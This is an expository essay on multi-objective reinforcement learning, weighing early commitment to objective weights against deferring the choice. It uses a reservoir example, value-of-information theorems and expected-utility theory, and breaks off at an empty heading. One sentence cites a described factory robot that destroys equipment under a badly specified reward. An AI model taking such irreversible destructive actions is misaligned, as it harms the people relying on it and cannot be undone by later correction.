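# Choosing an AI agent's objective weights before or after training: the value and cost of waiting

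## What it means to choose the weights late

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents pursuing several goals at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to maximise the total. The rule it learns for picking an action in each situation is its policy. Many practical problems don't come with a single reward to maximise. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The operator wants electricity, farmers downstream want irrigation water, people on the shore want no floods, and a decision that helps one of them often hurts another.

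Someone has to choose an AI agent's objective weights, the numbers that set how much each goal counts. Engineers usually practise early commitment, which means they fix the weights before training, combine the goals into one reward (so much for each unit of power, a large penalty for a flood) and train one policy on it. Deferral means training so that someone can still choose or change the weights afterwards. Engineers can do this by training a set of policies or one preference-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as an input and adjusts its behaviour to them. The person, group or process that then sets the weights is the later chooser. Deferral takes more resources than early commitment, so the question is when its benefits justify them.

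### From a list of returns to one score

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ (a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less) and a reward function. All of this carries over from the single-objective model except the last item. The reward is now a list of numbers, a vector, with one entry per objective. Adding up the discounted rewards over a run gives a vector return, and averaging over runs gives the policy's value:

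V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Policies are easy to rank when there is only one objective. When there are more, each policy has a vector of values, one per objective, and one policy may do better than another on electricity but worse on irrigation. A scalarisation is a function that turns each vector into a single number, so that the policies can be ranked. The most common one is the weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1.

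With a weighted sum, weighting the total gives the same answer as weighting each reward when it arrives and then adding them up, so any ordinary learning algorithm can be used once the weights are fixed. Other scalarisations generally lack this property, and algorithms that depend on it don't work with them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) still uses the same model, with a vector reward and a scalarisation indexed by the user's preference, and trains for a distribution of preferences.

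Not everyone accepts that the vector is necessary. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward captures everything people mean by goals. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the hypothesis allows for problems with several objectives, but implies that one can always convert them into single-objective problems first. They reply by describing situations in which the conversion is impossible, infeasible or a bad idea.

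### Training, choosing, running

These situations differ in when the weights become available relative to training and to execution, when the agent does its work. Early commitment means choosing the weights before training, while deferral means choosing them afterward, usually in a separate selection phase just before execution.

In the *known weights* scenario, the weights are available from the start, so one policy is enough. Converting the problem to one with a single reward is then always possible, but the converted problem may be very hard to solve if the scalarisation isn't a weighted sum.

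In the *unknown weights* scenario, the weights are given as explicit numbers after training. Roijers and colleagues use the example of a public transport system that trades commuting time against pollution. Economists can put a price on lost time, and the operator must buy pollution credits on a market where the price changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every price, then choose from it each day using the current price.

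In the *decision support* scenario, nobody ever writes the weights down. For example, a new train line would make the transport system faster but block a beautiful view, and the decision may fall to a committee whose members want different things. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give a medical case: a seriously ill patient can hardly state a formula for trading the chance of a cure against side effects, but can look at the available treatments and choose one. Roijers and colleagues think the difficulty of stating preferences in advance is the more important problem with fixing weights early. Weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than choosing between real alternatives, so decision analysts normally show people the alternatives before asking for their preferences.

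Unknown weights and decision support are the same problem for an algorithm, since both require a set of policies. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) still sorts methods by the division, but criticizes most of them for holding preferences constant when circumstances change. Hayes and colleagues had already added scenarios that cover some of this: the agent asks about preferences while it learns, preferences drift over time, or the user reviews a chosen policy before execution and may swap it for another.

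### Four policies

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. Suppose the reservoir has two objectives, electricity first and irrigation second, and training can produce four policies. Suppose also that every run of a policy gives the same result, so each run matches the policy's average. Let w be the weight on electricity and 1 − w the weight on irrigation.

| Policy | Electricity | Irrigation | Weighted score | Best when |
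|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w | w is above 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w | w is below 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w | never |

At exactly 0.6, A and C tie, and at 0.4 B and C do.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C would dominate a policy worth (5, 5), so that policy could be discarded. None of the four policies in the table dominates any other, so all four belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

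A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every trade-off the user might have. The policies it needs depend on which trade-offs we assume are possible. If the user's trade-off is some weighted sum, A, B and C are enough, and they form a convex coverage set. D is on the Pareto front, but no weighted sum selects it. It comes closest to being selected at w = 0.6, where it scores 5.6 and A and C each score 6.

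This is a general limitation of weighted sums. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé note that weighted sums find only solutions in convex areas of the Pareto front (D sits in a dent), and propose the Chebyshev function instead. For each policy, it multiplies the shortfall from an ideal point on each objective by a weight. The best policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, D's weighted shortfalls are both 1.6. The largest is 2 for A, 3.2 for C and 8 for B, so D wins.

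A real user might want D. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no set of mineral prices would make it the most profitable choice.

### When D matters

The smaller set can still be enough if the agent is allowed to randomise. It can toss a coin before each run to choose between A and C, and the average result, (8, 3), dominates D's. Roijers and colleagues show more generally that random mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or beat everything on the Pareto front, for any scalarisation that never penalises getting more of an objective. They conclude that one needs the Pareto front only when the scalarisation may be non-linear and the policies have to be deterministic.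 Some applications do require deterministic policies, since deciding a patient's treatment by coin toss may be unethical, and a randomised policy for a dam could endanger people downstream if it had some chance of opening all the gates.

But their result applies to scoring the *average* vector, and some users care about each run. Suppose the chooser wants as much electricity as possible, but irrigation must get at least 1 unit in every run. A breaks this rule. C and D both keep it, but C gives 6 units of electricity and D gives 8, so D is the best of the four. The coin toss between A and C breaks the rule whenever it lands on A. If the rule applied only to the average, the agent could follow A in five runs out of six and C in the sixth. That would average 9⅓ units of electricity and exactly 1 of irrigation, so D would again be unnecessary.

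The two cases are called scalarised expected returns (average first, then score) and expected scalarised returns (score each run, then average). *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a power plant. If regulators cap the plant's emissions over a whole year, it can make up for a bad day later, so the average is the right thing to score. If they fine the plant for every day above the limit, each day counts separately.

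With weighted sums, it makes no difference whether outcomes are averaged before or after they are scored, but with other scalarisations the order can reverse a choice. They give the example of a user who scores a result by adding the squares of its two entries. One gamble yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance; the other yields (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. If the outcomes are averaged first and then scored, the first gamble wins by 18 to 12.02. If each outcome is scored first and the scores are then averaged, the second wins by 19.4 to 19.

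A designer who doesn't yet know the user's scalarisation, and suspects that single runs will matter, must store the whole distribution of outcomes for each policy rather than just an average vector, because the later chooser will need it to work out which policy is best. The paper proposes discarding a policy if another has at least as high a chance of exceeding each threshold, and a higher chance for some.

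### Complaints about fixing the score in advance

Engineers who choose weights before training usually revise them. They write a reward function, train the agent, look at its behaviour, adjust the weights and train again until the result seems acceptable. The *Practical Guide* by Hayes and colleagues makes five criticisms of this workflow.

One problem is that this is a semi-blind manual search. The engineers see only the policies that their guesses produce, and an acceptable policy may be far from the best available. Another is that it leaves the decision with the wrong people. Whoever writes the reward has to guess what the actual decision makers (a government, say, in the case of the reservoir) want, and how the numbers will change behaviour. The effect on behaviour is harder to guess than it looks. In the example above, raising the weight on electricity from 0.61 to 0.99 changes nothing,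 since A is best throughout, but lowering it from 0.61 to 0.59 makes C the best policy and cuts electricity from 10 to 6.

They also complain that a single score makes an agent's decisions harder to explain. If a robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve, a single-score agent can only answer that swerving scored 3.451 lower. An agent that keeps the objectives separate could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then see whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong. The fourth complaint is that additive scalar rewards can't represent every preference, and fairness between several people is one hard case. The last is that when people change their minds, a single-objective agent needs retraining, while an agent with a set of policies can switch to another one.

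The case for choosing late rests on three of these complaints: the blind search, the misplaced decision and the changes of mind. The complaint about explanation is an argument for keeping separate estimates for each objective, which an agent could do even if its weights were fixed on the first day. The complaint about preferences that don't fit an additive reward is an argument against one kind of scalarisation, the weighted sum. A user who knows on day one that irrigation must get at least 1 in every run has no reason to wait.

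As evidence, the *Practical Guide* compares two studies of a wet clutch, in which a piston has to bring the plates together quickly but smoothly. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (2012) used a single reward in *Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*. They first learned a control signal on an approximate model of the clutch, then transferred it to the real one and improved it with a different reward based on the observed torque loss, with acceptable results. In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) tried several scalarisations on the same problem, compared the trade-offs each could reach, and used a simple search over their parameters to find more. According to the *Practical Guide*, some of the resulting policies were better than those in the earlier study.

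This supports the complaint about blind search, at least for one machine, but it is weaker evidence for deferring the choice of weights. The later study still turned the objectives into a score before each round of optimisation, but it did so many times and looked at the results. An engineer could do the same, pick the best policy and ship it with the weights permanently fixed.

### The argument for waiting

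Put as an argument, the case for deferral needs five premises:

1. The right weights are uncertain now.
2. Better information about them will come.
3. The later chooser will use it well.
4. The options will still exist by then.
5. The gain from choosing later exceeds the cost of keeping the choice open.

The uncertainty is the easiest to grant. Granat and Makowski write in *Multicriteria methodology for NEEDS* that for most problems even experienced analysts find it practically impossible to define the trade-offs beforehand. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting, because a chooser who will know no more next year than today will have no better grounds for choosing then.

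In the transport example, the better information comes from outside, as a market price. In decision support, much of it comes from the trained policies themselves. Granat and Makowski describe trade-offs as emerging during interactive analysis, while people work through the alternatives. Training a set of policies can therefore produce some of the information that waiting is supposed to bring, which is a strong reason to choose after training. This doesn't by itself justify leaving the choice open after deployment, because once the committee has seen the options and decided, the engineers could fix its answer permanently.

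The literature mostly assumes that the later chooser will choose well. Roijers and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest utility for the user. In the selection phase of their unknown-weights scenario, the system picks the policy that scores highest under the weights it receives, so nobody in that model can misuse the choice. In practice, a town council might be controlled by one group of residents, or might be careless, and then moving the decision from the engineers to the council would be no improvement.

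The right policy may be unavailable for two reasons. The set may never have contained it, as when a designer trains A, B and C for users with weighted-sum preferences and the chooser turns out to need D. Or the policy may no longer be achievable by the time someone chooses it. The *Practical Guide* discusses military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A new government can select a new plan from a set computed in advance, but it can't recover the years already spent on the old one, and switching orders also carries heavy penalties.

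Roijers and colleagues concede that computing a set of policies takes more work than computing one, and that how much more depends on the number of policies the set needs. They argue that the operator does this only once, ahead of time, when more computing power is available. That is persuasive for a transport system that would otherwise need a new plan every morning. A designer who expects the weights to change once, or not at all, benefits much less from the same computation.

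## What learning the weights is worth

For weighted sums, the gain from choosing later is easy to calculate. Suppose the reservoir's engineers must finish training before anyone knows w, the weight on electricity, but can put probabilities on its possible values (whether they can always do so is disputed). They could commit to one policy now, or train A, B and C and leave the choice to someone who will know w.

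### The average of the best scores

Each policy's weighted score is a straight line in w. V*(w) is the best score available at weight w, so it lies on the highest line, which is B's below 0.4, C's between 0.4 and 0.6, and A's above 0.6.

A function with this shape is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The proof works for any number of policies and objectives. Take a point halfway between two settings of the weights, and the policy that is best there. Its score at the halfway point is the average of its scores at the two ends, because its score is a straight line. At each end, the best policy for that end does at least as well. So V* at the halfway point can't exceed the average of V* at the two ends. The same reasoning holds for unequal mixtures and for whole probability distributions, where it is known as Jensen's inequality:

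E[V*(w)] ≥ V*(E[w])

The left side is the average score from choosing later, when the chooser can pick the best policy for whichever w turns up. The right side is the highest expected score, E[w·V], that a policy chosen early can achieve, where w·V is the weighted sum of the policy's values. Because those values don't depend on the weights, E[w·V] equals E[w]·V, the policy's score at the mean weights. Committing before the weights are known therefore means optimising for their mean, regardless of how far the true weights might be from it. The difference between the two sides is the value of perfect information about the weights.

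Suppose w is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The mean is 0.5, so engineers who commit before learning w will train C and get 6. Engineers who wait until they know w will pick A in one case and B in the other, and get 9 either way. The table compares this with two other distributions that have the same mean.

| Possible values of w | Commit now | Choose later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1, equal chance | 6 | 9 | 3 |
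| 0.55 or 0.45, equal chance | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the later chooser uses B for 40% of the possible weights and A for another 40%, averaging 8 with each, and C for the remaining 20%, averaging 6. The overall average score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6.

Learning the weights has value only when it could change which policy the chooser picks, so wider uncertainty doesn't always make waiting worth more. If w could be anything from 0.61 to 0.99, learning it would be worth nothing, because A is best throughout that range. If w is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65, learning it is worth 0.25, because the best policy changes from C to A between those two values.

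Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, complain that methods which first convert the problem to a single objective learn only an "average" policy. Their example is a virtual assistant. Someone asking for a weather report may want detailed answers and follow-up questions, while someone asking for turn-by-turn directions wants as few words as possible, and a designer who fixes the reward has to choose one trade-off for both. The complaint is fair, but "average" can mislead, because the best policy for the average weights doesn't have to be a compromise. If w is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance, the mean is 0.7 and the engineers should train A, which produces no irrigation, even though C would be better half the time.

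### Two cautions about averaging

The shortcut through the mean weights works only for weighted sums, but the inequality behind it holds for any scalarisation. The best policy for the user's actual scalarisation scores at least as high on it as any policy the engineers could have fixed in advance. Because this is true in every case, it is also true on average, so learning the scalarisation before choosing a policy never lowers the expected score.

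Using the shortcut where it doesn't apply can badly misestimate the gain from waiting. Suppose the user scores policies with the Chebyshev function, measured from the ideal point (10, 10), so that lower numbers are better. The weights are equally likely to be 0.8 on electricity and 0.2 on irrigation, or the reverse. C is the best single policy, with a loss of 3.2 in both cases. Someone who waited to learn the weights would choose D in the first case, for a loss of 1.6, and B in the second, for a loss of 2. The average loss would be 1.8, so waiting reduces it by 1.4. An engineer who used the mean weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would calculate C's loss as 2 and conclude that waiting reduces the loss by only 0.2.

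The other caution is that averaging over different values of w assumes that a point of score is worth the same whichever w is true. Making the weights add up to 1 is a convention, and other conventions represent the same trade-offs. Instead of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), an engineer could fix the weight on irrigation at 1 and let the weight on electricity be 9 or 1/9. Every user would still rank the policies as before. But A's expected score would now be about 45.6 and C's about 33.3, so the engineer who commits should train A instead of C. Choosing later would give an expected score of 50, a gain of about 4.4 on the new scale.

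Sometimes the application determines the scale. If the weights are prices, and irrigation water has a stable price while electricity's fluctuates, the second version is right because money is the common unit. When the weights stand for different people's priorities, there is no such obvious unit, and the engineers have to judge how much each person's gains count. The gain from waiting is never negative on any of these scales, but the scale affects both the size of the gain and the policy that waiting is compared with.

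### Good's theorem

The result about weights is a special case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Ten years earlier, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why it is better to bet on a horse using all the available evidence, if a probability based on part of the evidence is equally correct relative to that part. Good's theorem was a response to this puzzle. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out his proof.

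An agent must choose among several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. If she chooses now, she takes the act with the highest expected utility and can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Suppose she can first make a free observation with possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. After seeing outcome Eₖ, she will update her probabilities and take the act that is best by the new ones. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

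Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The value of choosing now can also be split up by outcome, since the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1 under each hypothesis:

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The last two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in where the maximum is taken. An agent who observes first can choose a different act for each outcome, while an agent who chooses now must use the same act for all of them. The agent who observes first therefore can't do worse, and does strictly better unless some act is best whatever the outcome.

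For an AI agent's objectives, the hypotheses are the possible weights, the acts are the trained policies, and the utilities are the scores. The exception is the case where w is either 0.55 or 0.45, because C is best for both values.

Others proved similar results before Good. Torsell notes that Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954, that Frank Ramsey left a similar one in an unpublished note that Brian Skyrms found in 1986, and that Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments about repeated bets in 1931.

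The theorem assumes that the observation is free, that the same acts are still available afterwards, and that observing doesn't change what those acts lead to. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates by conditionalisation (replacing her probability for a hypothesis with its probability given what she has observed), and expects to do both after observing. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

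These premises can fail at the reservoir. Asking farmers how much they value irrigation might remove an option by starting a campaign that makes it politically impossible to run A. An agent's own actions can also remove options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the reward badly. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

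Good's theorem also applies to information available before training. Good treated consulting one's existing records as an observation like any other, worth making if it takes practically no time or money. If a survey of water users would reveal whether w is 0.9 or 0.1, the engineers could run it first, train only A or only B, and get 9 from a single policy. The value of information therefore counts toward the value of deferral only when the information arrives too late to use in training.

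### Putting a price on an answer

In 1966 Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, used the same comparison to calculate the value of information. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before a decision. Someone who cares only about expected profit should pay at most the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. No real experiment on that quantity can be worth more, because at best it reveals as much as the clairvoyant would.

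In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the expected profit. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is 27 times as valuable because the company then knows exactly how high it can bid and still win.

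Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. Similarly, when there are three or more objectives, learning one objective's weight may be worth little until the chooser learns another, so adding up the value of learning each weight separately can understate the value of learning them all.

Real information about the weights is usually less reliable than a clairvoyant's answer. Suppose w is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and a survey reports the correct value with probability q and the other value otherwise. After a report of 0.9, the expected weight is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. A beats C only if this is above 0.6, which requires q to be above 0.625. The same threshold applies to B after a report of 0.1. At q = 0.75, the expected weight after a report of 0.9 is 0.7, so the chooser picks A and expects 7, a gain of 1. Above the threshold, the gain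 is 8q − 5, which reaches 3 when the survey is always right.

A survey that is right 60% of the time is evidence about w, and the chooser should update on it, but it is worth nothing here because C remains the best choice whatever the result. Engineers who expect only such a survey after deployment have no reason to train A and B for it. If they trained them anyway, a chooser who trusted the survey too much could do worse than with no survey at all. Following a coin toss, for example, gives 5 on average, compared with 6 for C.

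This calculation assumes the chooser knows for certain what the survey reported. Sometimes the evidence itself is uncertain, as when someone tries to infer a committee's priorities from an ambiguous discussion. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to agents who update on uncertain evidence using Richard Jeffrey's rule. For them too, free information never has negative expected value.

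### What each extra policy adds

Information has value only if the chooser has more than one policy to choose from. Suppose w is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the engineers train only C, the chooser gets 6 even after learning w exactly. If they train all three policies but the chooser learns nothing about w, the chooser still gets 6, because C is the best choice at the mean. The chooser gets 9 only when the engineers train all three and the chooser learns w, so spending money on just one of these would be a waste.

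This makes options and information complements, but not for every option. Suppose the engineers start with A and B. The chooser gets 5 without information and 9 with it, so the information is worth 4. If the engineers add C, the chooser gets 6 without information and still gets 9 with it, so the information is worth only 3. A good hedge like C reduces the value of learning the weights because it helps a chooser who won't learn them, whereas A and B are useful to one who will.

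*Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) proposes two measures that can be used to value such additions. Expected utility is the score each user gets from their best policy in the set, averaged over a probability distribution of users. Maximum utility loss is the most that any user could lose by having this set instead of the full set of optimal policies. Both measures assume that each user has some scalarisation, and according to Rodriguez-Soto (2026), so do most multi-objective methods.

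The table shows both measures for the reservoir, with every w from 0 to 1 equally likely. The last column gives the expected score if the chooser has to pick without learning w.

| Trained policies | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss | Score without learning w |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| A and C | 6.8 | 4 | 6 |
| A and B | 7.5 | 1 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 7.6 | 0 | 6 |

Adding A to C raises expected utility by 0.8 but leaves the maximum loss at 4, because a user who cares only about irrigation is no better off. Adding B as well reduces the maximum loss to 0. D would add nothing to any set that already contains A and B, since these users all have weighted-sum preferences.

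Expected utility can be compared directly with the cost of training if both are in the same units. Suppose every policy costs the same amount to train and the chooser will learn w exactly. The engineers should train all three policies if each costs less than 0.1, only A and B if each costs between 0.1 and 1.5, and only C if each costs more than 1.5. C is the best policy under early commitment, but it is the first to drop as the cost rises if the weights will become known later. An engineer who starts with C and adds policies one at a time can miss this. At a cost of 0.5 per policy, adding A and then B looks worthwhile at each step and gives 7.6 − 1.5 = 6.1, but A and B alone would give 6.5.

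When the chooser will learn w, extra policies have diminishing returns. A new policy helps only the users for whom it scores higher than every policy already in the set, and each of them gains only the difference between its score and the best existing one. As the set grows, that difference can shrink but never increase. For example, C adds 1.8 to a set containing only A, but 0.1 to a set containing A and B. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) gives a general mathematical treatment of this way of valuing sets, defining a set's utility as a weighted integral over all the scalarised problems.

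Hayes and colleagues point out that expected utility is meaningful only with a good prior distribution over scalarisations. Maximum loss needs no probabilities, but someone has to decide which users are possible, and the optimal set it is measured against is often infeasible to compute. Hayes and colleagues suggest replacing that set with a good reference set, such as all the policies found by the algorithms being compared. A loss of 0 would then mean only that no other algorithm found a better policy for any of those users.

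An older measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Hayes and colleagues compared it with expected utility while training an algorithm to run a simulated dam, where the objectives were to avoid floods and meet the demand for water. In the seventh round of training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. A designer who relied on hypervolume would have misjudged that round's value to users.

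The same example shows that training more policies doesn't guarantee more choice. Hayes and colleagues drew 30 sets of weights at random and trained a separate policy for each with a single-objective method. The vast majority ended up with nearly the same result. A method that rewarded diversity produced a much wider spread from a single training run. The number of policies doesn't show whether the 30 were the best ones for their weights or the training failed to find better ones. In the first case, learning a user's weights would be worth almost nothing for this dam, and the wider spread would help only users whose preferences aren't weighted sums. In the second, learning the weights could be worth much more.

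All of these figures also depend on the chooser knowing what each policy achieves. In reinforcement learning, the values are usually estimates, which can be noisy or biased. Hayes and colleagues warn that the chooser may therefore overlook the best policy, and that the chosen policy may perform differently from its estimate. If w turns out to be 0.7 and C's values have been overestimated at (7.5, 7.5), the chooser will pick C, expecting 7.5, and get 6, when A would have given 7. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of every policy in the set before anyone chooses, which is a further drawback of deferral.

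### Choosing what to ask

The later chooser may not know the weights either, and may have to question users to learn them. Questions take time and patience, so it makes sense to ask only those whose answers are likely to improve the choice. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start with a probability distribution over the person's utility function, which could come from data on similar people. They ask the question with the highest value of information, update the distribution, and repeat until the expected loss from acting on what they know falls below a preset threshold.

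At the reservoir, with every w from 0 to 1 equally likely, a natural question is whether electricity matters more than irrigation. If the answer is yes, the expected weight is 0.75 and A scores 7.5. If it is no, B scores 7.5. The question is worth 1.5, out of the 1.6 that learning w exactly would be worth, so with a stopping threshold of 0.2, no further question would be needed. Asking whether w is above 0.9 is worth only 0.35, because 90% of the time the answer is no and C remains the best choice.

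*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* describes a robotic car that is considering a toll road but doesn't know how its user values time against money. It could ask whether the user would rather arrive 10 minutes earlier or save $1. How useful the answer is depends on the toll. If the toll road saves 10 minutes and costs $5, a user who would rather save $1 won't want to take it, but a user who would rather arrive earlier might still think $5 is too much. Asking about $5 instead of $1 would tell the car which road the user prefers, whatever the answer.

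Asking the best question at each step can still go wrong. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier argues that this approach ignores the value of later questions when it evaluates the current one. He treats elicitation as a sequential decision problem, in which the agent plans its questions together. His model is a POMDP, a Markov decision process in which the agent can't directly observe the state, which here is the user's utility function.

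The unreliable survey shows how the step-by-step approach can fail. Suppose w is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and each person the chooser asks gives the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. One answer is worth nothing, as before, so a chooser who looks only one question ahead never asks anyone and chooses C, which scores 6. But two people will agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they are right about 69% of the time. That is enough to justify choosing A or B, with an expected score of about 6.54. When they disagree, the chooser uses C. The average score is 6.28, so the two questions together add 0.28, and the chooser should ask both if asking each one lowers the score by less than 0.14.

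## Whether expected-utility theory makes deferral unnecessary

An objector might say that waiting and questioning make up for work the engineers should have done at the start. If the people who depend on the reservoir have coherent preferences, a single number can represent how good each outcome is for them. The engineers should work out that number for each outcome, use it as the reward and train one policy to maximise it.

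The objection rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate it for reinforcement learning, where an outcome is a history of everything the agent observes and does. The preferences have to meet four conditions:

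- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same coin toss between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

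Anyone who meets all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a stronger result, which also derives the person's probabilities from her preferences.

### From a utility function to a reward

The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists but doesn't specify it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern construct the function from the person's choices between lotteries. Engineers who don't know whether the town would choose A or C can't use the theorem to find out, because that choice is an input to the construction.

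The utility function may not translate directly into a usable reward either. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always define a step's reward as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward may require a record of everything that has happened. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth condition: adding the same experience before two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

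They give the example of someone who dislikes variation in the total reward. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1. If the dislike is strong enough, the agent should choose whichever reward it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it has to remember the first reward, and adding that reward to the state solves the problem. If the fifth condition fails, then, the engineers need to include more information in the state, but they don't need to wait to choose the weights.

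### One scalar with a hidden variable

The main trouble with the objection is that an agent can maximise a single scalar without having fixed weights. Let w be the list of unknown weights, m whatever message about them arrives before the agent starts work, and π a plan that picks a trained policy for each possible message. The engineers can rank plans by one number:

E[w · V(π(m))]

In the earlier example, with electricity weighted 0.9 or 0.1, the best plan scores 6 if no message will arrive and 9 if a message will reveal the weight. The engineers have the same probabilities and maximise the same scalar in both cases.

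*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that an agent with several drives doesn't refute the claim that one reward is enough, because a designer can treat weightings that change with context as part of the state. At the reservoir, the engineers could add w to what the agent observes and set the reward to the weighted sum of electricity and irrigation at that w. This is an ordinary single-reward problem, and a policy trained on it is a preference-conditioned policy.

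Expected-utility theory is therefore compatible with deferral, provided that useful information will arrive after training.

### Paying for a longer menu

Economists have studied the same issue in reverse, asking what a person's willingness to pay for options reveals about her. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied preferences between menus, sets of options from which a person will later choose one. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate a preference for flexibility with someone who doesn't know whether she will want steak or salad tonight and so prefers a restaurant that serves both.

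Kreps assumes that her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, and that she likes a menu at least as much as any part of it. (This rules out anyone who would rather have fewer options.) He also assumes that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer menu that contains the first one doesn't help either. When the number of possible options is finite, rankings that meet these conditions are exactly the ones that fit the formula

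value of menu M = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the maximum over the options x in M

Each s is a possible future taste. The person ranks menus as if she were "uncertain about future tastes," in Kreps's words, and expected to learn her taste before choosing from the menu.

If w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the menus {A} and {B} are each worth 5, and the menu {A, B} is worth 9. A person who already knew her weights would value {A, B} the same as the better of its two members, so the extra value comes entirely from uncertainty. Adding C to {A, B} leaves the value at 9, so by Kreps's last condition, C can't improve {A, B, D} either.

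Accepting expected-utility theory does not make deferral unnecessary. A designer can have a complete and transitive ranking, represented by a single number, and still strictly prefer keeping a set of policies open to committing to any one of them.

But the result describes her choices without explaining them. An official who keeps options open to avoid blame could have the same ranking as one who expects to learn something. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that she will later choose as the formula predicts.

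### Likely tastes and important tastes

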